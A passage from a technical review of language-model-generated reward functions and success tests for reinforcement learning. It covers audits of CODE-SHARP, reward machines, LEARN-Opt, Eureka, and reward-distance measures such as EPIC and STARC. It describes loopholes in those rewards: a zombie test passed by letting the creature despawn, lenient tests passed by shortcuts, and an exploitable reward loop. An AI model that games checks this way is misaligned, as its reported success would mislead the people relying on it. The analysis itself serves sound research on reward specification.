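| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Eat a cow | 65.7% | 57.1% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5% | 1.2% | 97.3% | 86.3% |
| Defeat a skeleton | 7.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Mean of all 22 | 67.2% | 44.2% | 39.8% | 39.2% |
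| Median of all 22 | 94.8% | 38.9% | 8.1% | 15.8% |

CODE-SHARP did much better on achievements that need many steps, such as iron tools, but far worse than ELLM and OMNI on defeating zombies.

In a longer run on Craftax-Extended, a bigger version of the game, CODE-SHARP produced about 90 skills. A model then wrote plans that combined them to complete four long tasks. The agent scored 50.5 overall, against 47.9 for an agent that had trained on the game's own rewards and then on each task separately. Bornemann and colleagues treat this score as evidence that the skills are varied and well defined, but it is indirect evidence about any single success test, because a plan can leave out a skill that doesn't work.

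### The audit

For the audit, Bornemann and colleagues manually matched each skill in the archive with a test they had verified as correct for that skill's goal. They then stopped the agent from learning and had it attempt each skill in at least 150 episodes. If the success rates under the two tests differed, the generated test was wrong.

The audit covered Craftax-Classic, XLand-MiniGrid and AI2-THOR. XLand-MiniGrid is a grid world where the rules for combining objects change from episode to episode. AI2-THOR is a three-dimensional household simulator, and the agent worked in one of its kitchens. AI2-THOR's source code was too long to give the model, so the model received only the initial state.

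| | Craftax-Classic | XLand-MiniGrid | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in the archive with a wrong success test | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Skills in the archive that exactly duplicate another | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Skills that the judge accepted and the learnability filter rejected | 7.1% | 11.7% | 18.9% |

All the wrong tests were for skills that involve killing a creature, and they all had the same fault. They treated the disappearance of a creature as its defeat. In simplified form, such a test looks like this:

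```
zombie_defeated(previous, current):
    for each zombie z in previous:
        if z is not in current:
            return true
    return false
```

But the game also removes creatures that are out of the agent's view. An agent could therefore earn the reward by walking away from a zombie and waiting for the game to delete it. A correct test has to rule this out, for example by checking where the zombie was:

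```
zombie_defeated(previous, current):
    for each zombie z in previous:
        if z is not in current
           and z was directly in front of the agent:
            return true
    return false
```

A zombie directly in front of the agent is in view, so if it disappears, something has killed it.

The fault may help explain why CODE-SHARP and CODE-FRP, which both use these success tests, did badly at defeating zombies. It can't explain all of CODE-SHARP's weak results, though, because its agent also never learned to place a stone or to sleep and wake up, and neither involves a creature.

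Killing a creature is an event, so a test that uses only the states before and after it has to infer that it happened. The game records defeating a zombie as an achievement, but Bornemann and colleagues had removed the achievements from the source code given to the model. Craftax-Extended counts the monsters killed on each level, and its generated test for killing eight monsters reads that count.

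Most goals in the other two environments are easier to check because the simulator's current state records whether they are met, such as whether the agent is holding a key or a potato is sliced. Neither environment has creatures that can vanish, so the model could not make the same mistake. The difference between 9.6% and 0% is probably due more to the goals than to how carefully the model wrote the tests.

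For the same reason, 9.6% is not a general error rate for the model, even in Craftax-Classic. The error rate among creature-killing skills must have been much higher, and a game with more fighting would probably have produced a higher overall rate. The system ran for 25 rounds and added at most two skills in each, so 9.6% corresponds to at most about five wrong tests per run.

### What the audit could miss

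The audit covers only the skills that reached the archive. The judge discards at least eight of every ten proposals, and the learnability filter removes some of the rest. The rate of wrong tests among all proposals is therefore unknown. If the judge is good at spotting wrong tests, that rate is higher than the 9.6% found in the audit.

Comparing frequencies can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 60 of 150 episodes pass the generated test and 60 pass the verified test, but only 40 pass both.

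| | Verified test: success | Verified test: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated test: success | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Generated test: failure | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Both tests give a success rate of 40%, so comparing the rates reveals no error. But the generated test has 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, which means that a third of the episodes it counts as successes are failures, and it misses a third of the real successes. Comparing the two tests episode by episode would reveal these errors without any further runs. The disappearing-creature error was easy to detect because it mostly shifts the success rate in one direction.

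Rare errors are harder to catch. If a test goes wrong in 1% of episodes, the chance that 150 episodes contain no error is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. The episodes also cover only situations that the frozen agent reaches, so they miss any errors in situations that only a better agent would reach.

A skill's code can also depart from its description when its success test is correct. Bornemann and colleagues found duplicate skills in AI2-THOR by comparing each skill's success test, conditions and prerequisites. When they looked at the matches, the descriptions seemed to include different chains of prerequisites that were missing from the code, which may have misled the judge. These skills count as having correct success tests, even though part of the description is false.

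### Descriptions and tests in a printed archive

The paper lists all 93 skills from one run on Craftax-Extended, which was not part of the audit. Several of the skills have success tests that are less strict than their descriptions.

| Skill | Description | Success test | Another way to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaceCraftingTable | Place a crafting table using wood | A crafting table is nearby | Walk back to an old table |
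| OpenChestForArrowsLevel1 | Open a chest in the dungeon to get arrows | The agent has at least one arrow | Craft an arrow |
| MineStalagmiteLevel2 | Mine stalagmites in the mines to get stone | The agent has at least one stone | Mine stone somewhere else |
| MineCoalNearWaterLevel2 | Mine coal near water in the mines | The agent is in the mines and has coal | Bring coal from another level |

CODE-SHARP has a partial safeguard against this. When it chooses a new target for the agent, it leaves out skills whose success tests are already true, so an agent carrying arrows will not get the chest skill. An agent without arrows could still get that skill and pass the test by crafting arrows.

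The printed tests are condensed, and the programs that ran may be stricter. For gathering materials, the prompt for writing the code specifies a comparison with the previous state, so that the test is true only when the amount has gone up. The prompt for proposing skills specifies a fixed amount instead. In the pickaxe example, the agent has one piece of wood and goes back to mine a second, so a test for "at least one piece of wood" would reward it even if it mined nothing more.

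A generous test is sometimes more useful than a literal one. The skill for making a stone pickaxe needs a crafting table nearby, no matter who placed it or when, and an agent that returns to an old table saves wood. The test for PlaceCraftingTable checks what the other skills need, even though it doesn't match its own description. Whether such a test counts as an error depends on how literally the auditor reads the description, and so does any overall error rate.

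### Longer lists of prerequisites

Bornemann and colleagues report that the model made more mistakes in CODE-FRP, where it had to list every prerequisite in a chain, than in CODE-SHARP, where it listed only the immediate ones. They give no error rates for this comparison. The mistakes were in the lists of prerequisites, since the success tests were the same in both versions.

We should expect some increase simply because the lists are longer. If each entry has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a list of two entries contains a mistake about 6% of the time. A list of nine, the number of steps that can come before mining a diamond, contains one about 24% of the time. Short lists don't eliminate the problem, because a skill inherits any mistakes in the skills it relies on. But correcting a mistake in MineStone once fixes it for every skill that uses MineStone.

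CODE-FRP also had lower mean success rates in all three environments: 44.2% against 67.2% in Craftax-Classic, 22.8% against 61.6% in XLand-MiniGrid, and 44.0% against 56.1% in AI2-THOR. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from wrong lists, because CODE-FRP also lacks the rule that finds the right prerequisite again at every step, which helps even when every list is correct.

### Can a mutation make the goal easier?

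CODE-SHARP also revises skills already in the archive, a step called mutation. It picks a skill at random, favouring those with low success rates, and has the model write five new versions. The current agent tries each version without further training. If the best one has a higher success rate than the existing skill, it replaces that skill.

This would be a problem if a new version could change the success test. For example, if a mutation lowered the requirement for a skill from killing eight monsters to killing four, the success rate would go up and the easier version would replace the original under the same name, even though the agent would be no better at fighting.

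The prompt for proposing mutations forbids any change to the success condition, and the prompt for writing the code requires the condition to match the original exactly. However, the second prompt also tells the model to correct small logical errors in the success condition, and the model rewrites the whole program, including the test. One suggested type of mutation is adjusting numerical thresholds, though only in the conditions. The published algorithm then compares only success rates. Automatically comparing the old and new tests would be a simple safeguard, and the audit already uses a similar method to find duplicates.

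There is no sign that such a change took place. In the long Craftax-Extended run, mutations raised the average success rate of the skills they altered from 24.3% to 41.0%. The improvements that Bornemann and colleagues describe came from adding missing prerequisites or reordering conditions. For instance, one skill for killing an orc sent the agent down to the dungeon before it made a stone sword, and the new version reversed the two steps. The evidence from XLand-MiniGrid is stronger because they measured success there with fixed achievements that a mutation could not alter. Mutated skills that corresponded to an achievement had, on average, more than double the success rate of the original versions.

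### Reward machines

In CODE-SHARP, the order of the steps comes from the prerequisites. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, have a model write the order down explicitly, as a reward machine. This is a small diagram of the stages of a task. It has a set of stages, one of which is the start and at least one of which is final. Certain events move the task from one stage to another, and each move can carry a reward. Short programs called labelling functions look at the simulator and determine whether an event has happened. If u is the current stage, s′ the new state of the environment and a the action, the next stage is

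u′ = δ(u, L(s′, a))

where L gives the event and δ is the diagram's table of moves.

Their simplest example is DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. GPT-4o wrote this machine for it:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent is holding a key | Has key | +0.2 |
| Has key | The agent is no longer holding a key | Start | −0.2 |
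| Has key | A door is open | Door open | +0.3 |
| Door open | The agent is at the goal | Finished | +1.0 |

An instruction such as "first the red one, then the blue" requires a record of what has already been done. The current stage provides that record, even if the environment doesn't keep one. The agent receives a description of the current stage along with its usual observations.

The format also divides a goal into parts that a person can check separately. Each labelling function is a small success test. The test for holding a key is a single line that checks whether the agent is carrying an object and whether that object is a key. A person can use the diagram to check whether the events come in the right order and whether the rewards make sense.

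Some of the printed machines contain faults that such a check would find. In UnlockToUnlock, a task with two locked doors, the labelling function for entering the goal room returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. This test, marked as an "example check" in a code comment, is correct only for layouts that put the goal room there. In the same machine, entering the room gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the task, so an agent that enters before picking up the ball can no longer get the reward of 1 for the ball.

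### How good is the evidence that the machines are correct?

As one kind of evidence, Creus Castanver and colleagues report that agents trained with the machines did well, including on UnlockToUnlock, where they earned almost the maximum reward. But the agents also received the environment's own reward for completing the task. A machine with mistakes can still guide an agent to that reward, so successful training is weak evidence that the machine is right.

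Creus Castanver and colleagues also argue theoretically that if no loop through the stages has a positive total reward, and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing, then an agent that is optimal with the machine is also optimal for the original task. DoorKey has no such loop, because dropping the key subtracts the same reward that picking it up added. They state that all their machines meet the condition.

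The machine they print for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, does not meet that condition. Moving close to the object earns 0.2 and grasping it earns another 0.4. Letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to the start, where the agent can collect the 0.2 again. Each loop of approaching, grasping and releasing earns a net 0.2. Completing the task directly earns 2.9, so fifteen loops earn more before discounting. The penalty for letting go should be 0.6, which would cancel the gain. Agents that used the machine did better on most tasks than agents with only the sparse reward, so they evidently didn't get stuck in this loop on those tasks. Like the theorem on potential-based shaping, the argument doesn't protect against a wrong task reward.

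People checked and corrected some of the machines. A second model criticises each draft over several rounds, and a person can replace that model or add comments. Three of the seven environments or task groups the paper lists needed human help. In one, the machine didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up. In another, the rewards were too sparse. In Meta-World, the agent learned to grasp the object but didn't move it to its destination until a person changed the sizes of the rewards.

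The largest test covered 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid. Open-weight models of various sizes from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote the machines and the labelling functions. Another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged whether they were correct. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the best. Mistral-Small was better at writing the diagram than the code.

No person corrected any of these machines, and the paper relies on the judge's verdicts to establish whether they are correct. The judge had not written any of the machines, but it belongs to the same family as one of the strongest models it judged, and models from one family may miss the same errors. In CODE-SHARP, a model also judged the code before people audited it, and every wrong test in Craftax-Classic had passed that judge.

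## How much does reading the source code help?

A reward function needs details that a one-sentence task description leaves out. In one of the tasks used to test Eureka, the description for a robot arm is "To open the cabinet door". The reward code has to refer to the simulator's variable for the door's position and set the value at which the door counts as open. Nobody could work out that value from the description. Ma and colleagues set it at 0.39, and a later study with almost the same description set it at 0.35.

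Source code also shows how the simulator scales and encodes each variable. In Craftax-Extended, the bigger of the two Craftax games in the CODE-SHARP experiments, a pickaxe value of 2 means a stone pickaxe. The code also contains the rules, which matter most where they differ from what a reader would expect. In Craftax-Classic, the game in the main CODE-SHARP experiments, the recipe for an iron pickaxe includes coal, and the player has to be near a crafting table and a furnace at the same time. In Minecraft, the recipe is three iron ingots and two sticks, and the player can smelt the iron in one place and make the pickaxe in another.

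### Craftax-Classic without its source code

To test what happens when the model can't read these rules, Bornemann and colleagues ran CODE-SHARP on Craftax-Classic using Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the game's source code in the prompt. Without the code, the model still received the game's state variables and the types of objects and creatures in the game. They scored the trained agents on the game's own 22 achievements.

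| Success rate over 22 achievements | With source code | Without source code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.3% | 62.3% |
| Median | 96.3% | 96.8% |

Without the source, the model used Minecraft's recipes. It never produced working skills for making iron tools or mining diamonds, which are three of the 22 achievements. The mean across all 22 fell by 11 percentage points, equivalent to losing 2.4 achievements (0.11 × 22). In the main experiment, which used a larger model, agents made each of the two iron tools about 95% of the time and mined a diamond 16% of the time, which adds up to about 2.1 achievements. If the rates were similar here, losing these three achievements explains most of the fall.

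The median of 22 rates is the average of the 11th and 12th highest. Since no rate can exceed 100%, a median of 96.8% means that at least twelve achievements had rates of 93.6% or higher without the source code. The lost achievements fell into the bottom ten, whose exact rates don't affect the median. The median could easily have fallen too. In the main experiment, the iron tools ranked 11th and 12th, and setting them and the diamond to zero would have cut the median from 94.8% to about 77%.

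A success test can be correct even if the model gets the recipe wrong. The test for an iron pickaxe only has to check the player's inventory, while the recipe determines the conditions and prerequisite skills for making one. If the model overestimates the wood needed, the agent wastes some time but still gets its pickaxe. If the model leaves out the furnace, the agent may stand at the crafting table and never make anything. Bornemann and colleagues similarly conclude that training can tolerate imprecise expectations but not qualitatively wrong ones. Their comparison shows that source code helped agents reach more goals, but it gives no error rate for success tests written without the source.

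The comparison also gives no measure of how much results vary between runs. That variation can be large. In the main experiment, one run reached 39% on diamonds when the average was 16%. The choice of model also affects the score. With source code, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6 points higher than the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B did in the main experiment, a difference about half as large as the effect of removing the source code.

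Source code may matter less where a simulator works as people would expect. In the household simulator AI2-THOR, Qwen3.5-27B was given only the initial state of a kitchen. The median success rate over 98 kitchen tasks was still 66.7%, and the audit found no wrong success tests. It is common knowledge, for example, that a knife slices a potato. XLand-MiniGrid would be a harder test because its rules change, but Bornemann and colleagues compared results with and without source code only on Craftax-Classic.

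### A written description in place of code

Source code is sometimes unavailable because the simulator is proprietary or the robot is learning in the real world. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system for this situation. A person supplies a one-line objective and a description of what each observation and action means. The language model writes its own task metric, so the person doesn't need to provide one.

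LEARN-Opt first has the model extract a numbered list of observations and actions from the description. The model then writes eight reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each one and records what the agent does. To compare the agents, the model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a numerical measure of it, and writes code to compute the measure and rank the results. It does this three times, and the system picks the best reward function by a vote among the three rankings. The winning function and its scores go back to the model for revision, for five rounds in all.

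Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a newer release of Eureka ten times each on five tasks in IsaacLab, the successor to Isaac Gym, with GPT-4.1 nano as the language model. They then trained agents on each final reward with four new random seeds and scored the agents on metrics they had chosen themselves. Of the two methods, only Eureka used those metrics during its search.

| Task and metric | IsaacLab's own reward | Eureka, mean of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, mean of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
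|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error, × 10⁻³ (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the door open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

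On average, both systems' rewards did worse than IsaacLab's own on all five tasks. The best of each system's ten rewards did better on four tasks, though many of these differences could be due to chance. Picking the best also required the preset metrics. A LEARN-Opt user wouldn't have these, so they could train all ten rewards but would need another way to choose between them.

Cardenoso and Caarls also gave LEARN-Opt the preset metrics. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and cabinet results barely changed, and cartpole got worse. So on at least two tasks, the metrics the model wrote for itself seem to have been a poorer guide than the preset ones.

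These results don't show that a description is as good as source code. The two systems also differ in how they prompt the model and judge its rewards. In addition, the descriptions contain information from the source code, so LEARN-Opt gets some of that information without reading the code. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted the descriptions from the documentation of a similar set of environments and added details from IsaacLab's code. Their cabinet description states that the door counts as open when its joint position is above 0.35, the same threshold that their metric uses. LEARN-Opt beat Eureka most clearly on the cabinet task, and Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure there to a gap between the objective and the information in its source code excerpt.

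Handwritten descriptions can contain mistakes. The humanoid's description gives the number of observations as 36, which is the number for the ant, instead of 75. The list that follows is complete, so the mistake may have done no harm. Source code excerpts can also leave out relevant variables. The humanoid's observation code in Isaac Gym included `potentials`, the variable used to compute the task metric. The IsaacLab code doesn't include it, although the metric in the newer release of Eureka still uses it.

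### Choosing which variables the reward may use

Source code usually contains more variables than a reward needs, so the model has to choose among them. Ma and colleagues found that on the tasks they tried, Eureka did better when it started from an expert's reward, even a poor one. They suggest that people are good at picking relevant variables but worse at combining them into a reward.

*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing variables and combining them as separate tasks. Its system uses the same version of GPT-4 as Eureka. In odd-numbered rounds, GPT-4 tries different variables from those in the best reward so far. In even-numbered rounds, if that reward has a higher success rate than the average of 16 first attempts, GPT-4 keeps its variables and changes the formulas. If the reward falls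 short, the next prompt includes only the first and last lines of its code, so that GPT-4 doesn't keep copying a mediocre solution.

The system also keeps a table of how often past rewards used each variable and how much the variable contributed to success, whereas Eureka's prompt keeps only the latest winning reward. The system estimates each variable's contribution by dividing each reward's success rate equally among the variables it used. A reward with three variables and a 60% success rate adds 0.2 to each, even if one of them had no effect. GPT-4 then favours variables that have contributed a lot but been used less often.

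Reading the source code helps GPT-4 find variables that raise the measured success rate, but these may not be the variables named in the task description. Heng and colleagues used the same 20 two-handed tasks as Eureka, including the kettle task, where the success test checks only that the spout is near the bucket. A reward that tracked the simulated water would get credit only for bringing the spout near the bucket, whether or not any water went in.

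### When the prompt contains the success condition

If the prompt includes the benchmark's success test, the model can copy the test into its reward without working out what the stated goal means. A good score is then weak evidence that the model can turn a goal described in words into a reward function.

Lee and colleagues leave the success test in the environment code for their system, Reward Design Agent, and mention in the prompts that it is there. For the charger task, the test is a function called `evaluate`. The first reward that GPT-5 wrote for this task agrees with the test because it calls `evaluate` and uses the outputs in three of the reward's eight terms. Those three terms are worth up to 11 of the 14.8 points available at each step.

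GPT-5 still had to work out how to reward approaching, grasping and holding the charger, and how to weight each term. Anyone who has a reliable success test and wants a dense reward should probably put the test in the prompt. Lee and colleagues also have GPT-4.1 score how well videos of the trained agents match the instruction, and copying `evaluate` does not guarantee a high score.

Other systems hide more of the success condition, to varying degrees.

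| System | What the model reads before writing the reward | What it can learn about the benchmark's success condition |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The task sentence and the observation code | Scores on the task metric after each round, and sometimes a leftover variable |
| CODE-SHARP on Craftax-Classic | The source code without references to achievements | No direct information; the model chooses its own goals |
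| Reward Design Agent | The instruction and environment code, including the success test | The exact test, which the reward can call |
| LEARN-Opt | The objective and a written description | For the cabinet task, the threshold, in words |
| Heng and colleagues' system | A rewritten task description and the state variables | Goal states, in words, and success rates from earlier rounds |

The test still influences Eureka's rewards when it is removed from the prompt, because Eureka uses it as the metric for choosing the winning reward in every round. CODE-SHARP hides the most from the model. The drawback is that the achievements removed from the code included the game's own record of kills.

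In Heng and colleagues' system, the success condition reaches the reward writer indirectly. They were concerned that a user's description might contradict an expert's success code, as some of the door task descriptions seem to, so they have GPT-4 read both in a separate conversation and rewrite the description in a fixed format that includes the goal state of each object. The conversation that writes the reward includes this new description but not the success code. If the code is wrong and GPT-4 follows it over the user's description, the new description will be wrong too.

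A cleaner experiment would keep the code fixed and change the instruction. For example, researchers could ask for a closed drawer in an environment whose success test checks for an open one. If the model still wrote a reward for opening the drawer, it would be following the code rather than the instruction.

### Could the models have seen the rewards before?

A model could also have learned a benchmark's reward from its training data. Ma and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for Eureka, because GPT-4's knowledge cutoff was September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around that time or later. But some of the tasks have older versions. OpenAI's Gym, a 2016 collection of environments, includes a humanoid task with an official reward, and Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on that task. They acknowledge that GPT-4's rewards might have differed only cosmetically from ones in its training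 data.

The Eureka paper checked this by calculating both Eureka's reward and the expert's reward for each step of an agent's training run. The correlations were mostly weak, and a few were negative. They also tended to be weaker on harder tasks. This makes it unlikely that Eureka's rewards were usually just the expert's rewards written differently.

It is much weaker evidence against memorisation in general. GPT-4 could have recalled a reward in the first round and changed it heavily in later ones. A recalled reward with different weights might also correlate poorly with the original. A strong correlation wouldn't prove memorisation either, because any two sensible rewards for balancing a pole will depend on the pole's angle.

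The argument from dates does not apply to newer models. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 on ManiSkill3, a 2024 benchmark that comes with hand-written dense rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls used GPT-4.1 nano on versions of tasks that had been public for years. Ma and colleagues also promised to release the rewards that Eureka generated, so a newer model may have seen both an expert's reward and GPT-4's improved version in training. If so, results on these benchmarks could overstate how well the model would perform in an unfamiliar environment.

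None of the five studies compared here directly tests whether models have memorised rewards. Researchers could test this by asking a model for a benchmark's reward without showing it any code, or by using environments released after the model's training data ends. The CODE-SHARP run without source code gives a hint about a related question, whether the model had memorised the game's rules. Qwen3.5-27B used Minecraft's recipes even though Craftax had been public since 2024, so it either had not memorised Craftax's rules or failed to apply them.

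## How can two reward functions be compared without training an agent?

The step-by-step correlation that Ma and colleagues used to check for recalled rewards can be low even when two rewards have the same optimal behaviour. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) took a reward for reaching a goal among bouncing balls and added potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal behaviour. The correlation between the original and shaped rewards was only about 0.18.

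Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't reliably show whether they favour the same behaviour. If an agent has two actions, rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 100) both favour the second action, though they differ by 99 on it. Rewards of (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) differ by only 0.01 on each action but favour opposite actions. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, two rewards can rank all policies the same way despite a large numerical difference, or in opposite orders despite a small one.

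Comparing two reward functions by training an agent on each is slow, and the result depends on the learning algorithm. It also shows only the agent's top choice in one environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

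### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare rewards directly. It treats two rewards as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and adding potential-based shaping gives the other, because neither change affects the optimal policies.

The calculation begins with canonicalisation, which rewrites each reward r in a standard form that contains no shaping:

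C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

The lower-case letters stand for the transition in question, a move from state s to state s′ by action a. The capitals stand for states and actions drawn at random, independently of one another, and E is the average over those draws. Suppose r includes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average of Φ over the randomly drawn states. The shaping then cancels:

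| Term in C(r) | What the shaping contributes |
|---|---|
| r(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γr(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| − r(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γr(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |
| Total | 0 |

The next step is to compute both canonical rewards on a sample of transitions and take their Pearson correlation, ρ. Multiplying either reward by a positive number leaves ρ unchanged. The EPIC distance is

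D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

Equivalent rewards have ρ = 1 and a distance of 0, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Unrelated rewards, with ρ = 0, are about 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.6 or 0.7 is close to that of a random reward.

### An example with three actions

For example, an environment might have one state and three equally weighted actions, with γ = 0 so that only the immediate reward counts. Here, canonicalisation only subtracts each reward function's average from its values, so the trusted reference reward (0, 1, 2) becomes (−1, 0, 1).

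| Reward for actions 1, 2, 3 | Correlation with reference | EPIC distance | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2), the reference | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 2.1) | 0.04 | 0.69 | 3 |

The reward (0, 2, 1) is closer to the reference than (2, 0, 2.1), but an agent that maximises it takes the wrong action. The reward (2, 0, 2.1) is almost as far from the reference as an unrelated reward, yet an agent that maximises it takes the right action. Measuring a reward's distance from the reference therefore can't replace testing what an agent will do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no correlation between the EPIC distance of generated rewards and their benchmark scores.

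The distance contains information that the best action leaves out. If action 3 becomes unavailable, (0, 2, 1) leads to action 2, the better of the remaining two, and (2, 0, 2.1) leads to action 1, the worse. Gleave and colleagues found a similar pair of rewards, with an EPIC distance of 0.27, in a small grid world. Both had the same optimal policy when the agent always moved as intended, but if it sometimes slipped, only one of them made a detour away from a cliff worthwhile.

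### What the regret bound promises

Regret is the return an agent loses, measured by the reference reward R, by following the optimal policy for some other reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the reference reward. K depends on the sampled transitions. It has to be large enough that K times the sample's share of any transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at a given time step. If an optimal policy makes a transition that is missing from the sample, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

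With enough coverage, regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in an environment with different dynamics. But at ordinary distances the bound can be far too loose to be useful. In the three-action example, K is 3 and the root-mean-square size of the reference is 1.29. For the reward (0, 2, 1), at a distance of 0.5, the bound is 16 × 3 × 1.29 × 0.5, or about 31, but an agent can lose at most 2. The distance would have to be less than about 0.03 for the bound to fall below 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ would make the bound a hundred times larger.

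There is no matching lower bound on regret, so a large distance doesn't imply any regret, as (2, 0, 2.1) shows. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could provide a lower bound for every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward and regret is always zero.

Skalse and colleagues object that the bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity. A reward function that includes a lot of shaping, for example, can have large values even when the difference in return between the best and worst policies is small. An agent could then lose almost all of that difference while the loss stayed small relative to ‖R‖₂.

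The theory also assumes a task that never ends, where adding the same number to every step's reward changes all returns equally. EPIC ignores such constants. Suppose success gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. Adding 1 to every step's reward leaves the EPIC distance at 0. But with a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that succeeds immediately now gets a return of 11, while one that hovers near the goal forever gets 20. The charger task has the same problem. The EPIC distance reflects it only if the sample includes a final state where the agent keeps receiving 0, because the extra 1 is not added there.

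The bound concerns optimal policies, so a sparse reward and a well-shaped version of it have a distance of 0 even if an agent can learn from only one of them.

### DARD

EPIC's canonicalisation pairs states at random, so it needs the reward for transitions that could never happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. This is a serious problem for neural network rewards, which can give arbitrary numbers for inputs unlike their training data. Reward code applies the same formula to every input, but impossible transitions can still distort the result. If a program calculates speed from the change in position, a jump of 10 metres in a sixtieth of a second gives a speed of 600 metres per second, and a few such values could dominate the averages.

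Wulfe and colleagues changed the formula so that the random next states come from a model of the environment's dynamics. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

EPIC and DARD, which both measure the distance between reward functions, ranked two learned rewards differently on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One reward was learned by fitting reward values directly, and agents trained on it reached an average return of 82. The other was learned from comparisons between trajectories, and agents trained on it reached only 33. On transitions from random actions, EPIC put the worse reward closer to the reference, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD correctly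 put the better reward closer, at 0.050 against 0.064.

DARD requires a supplied or learned model of the dynamics, and the distance is meaningful only if the dynamics stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as happens with short time steps and a smooth reward such as minus the distance to a goal. Many dense robot rewards are like this. Skalse and colleagues add that the last term can still include impossible transitions, since S″ is a state reachable from s′ and not necessarily from S′. They also note that DARD has no proven regret bound.

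### STARC

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each one puts both rewards in a standard form, divides each by its size, and measures the distance between the results. One standard form is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is how much the agent gains by taking action a first and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. It removes shaping, and also any difference between rewards that averages out over the possible next states or concerns only impossible ones.

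A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. EPIC can give such a pair a positive distance. The STARC distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. Regret here covers any switch from one policy to another that the second reward ranks at least as high, not only the choice of an optimal policy.

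This guarantee doesn't reverse the result of the three-action example. With the usual measure of size, STARC gives exactly twice the EPIC distance there, 1.00 for (0, 2, 1) and 1.38 for (2, 0, 2.1). The reward (2, 0, 2.1) is far from the reference because it would reward a switch from action 2 to action 1, even though an agent that fully optimises it never ends up taking action 1.

Skalse and colleagues measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the standard form above.

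In larger environments, STARC distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the reference reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance from the reference was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the reference. The order was right, so the estimates could still rank candidates, but the 0.90 didn't show that the shaped reward was equivalent to the reference.

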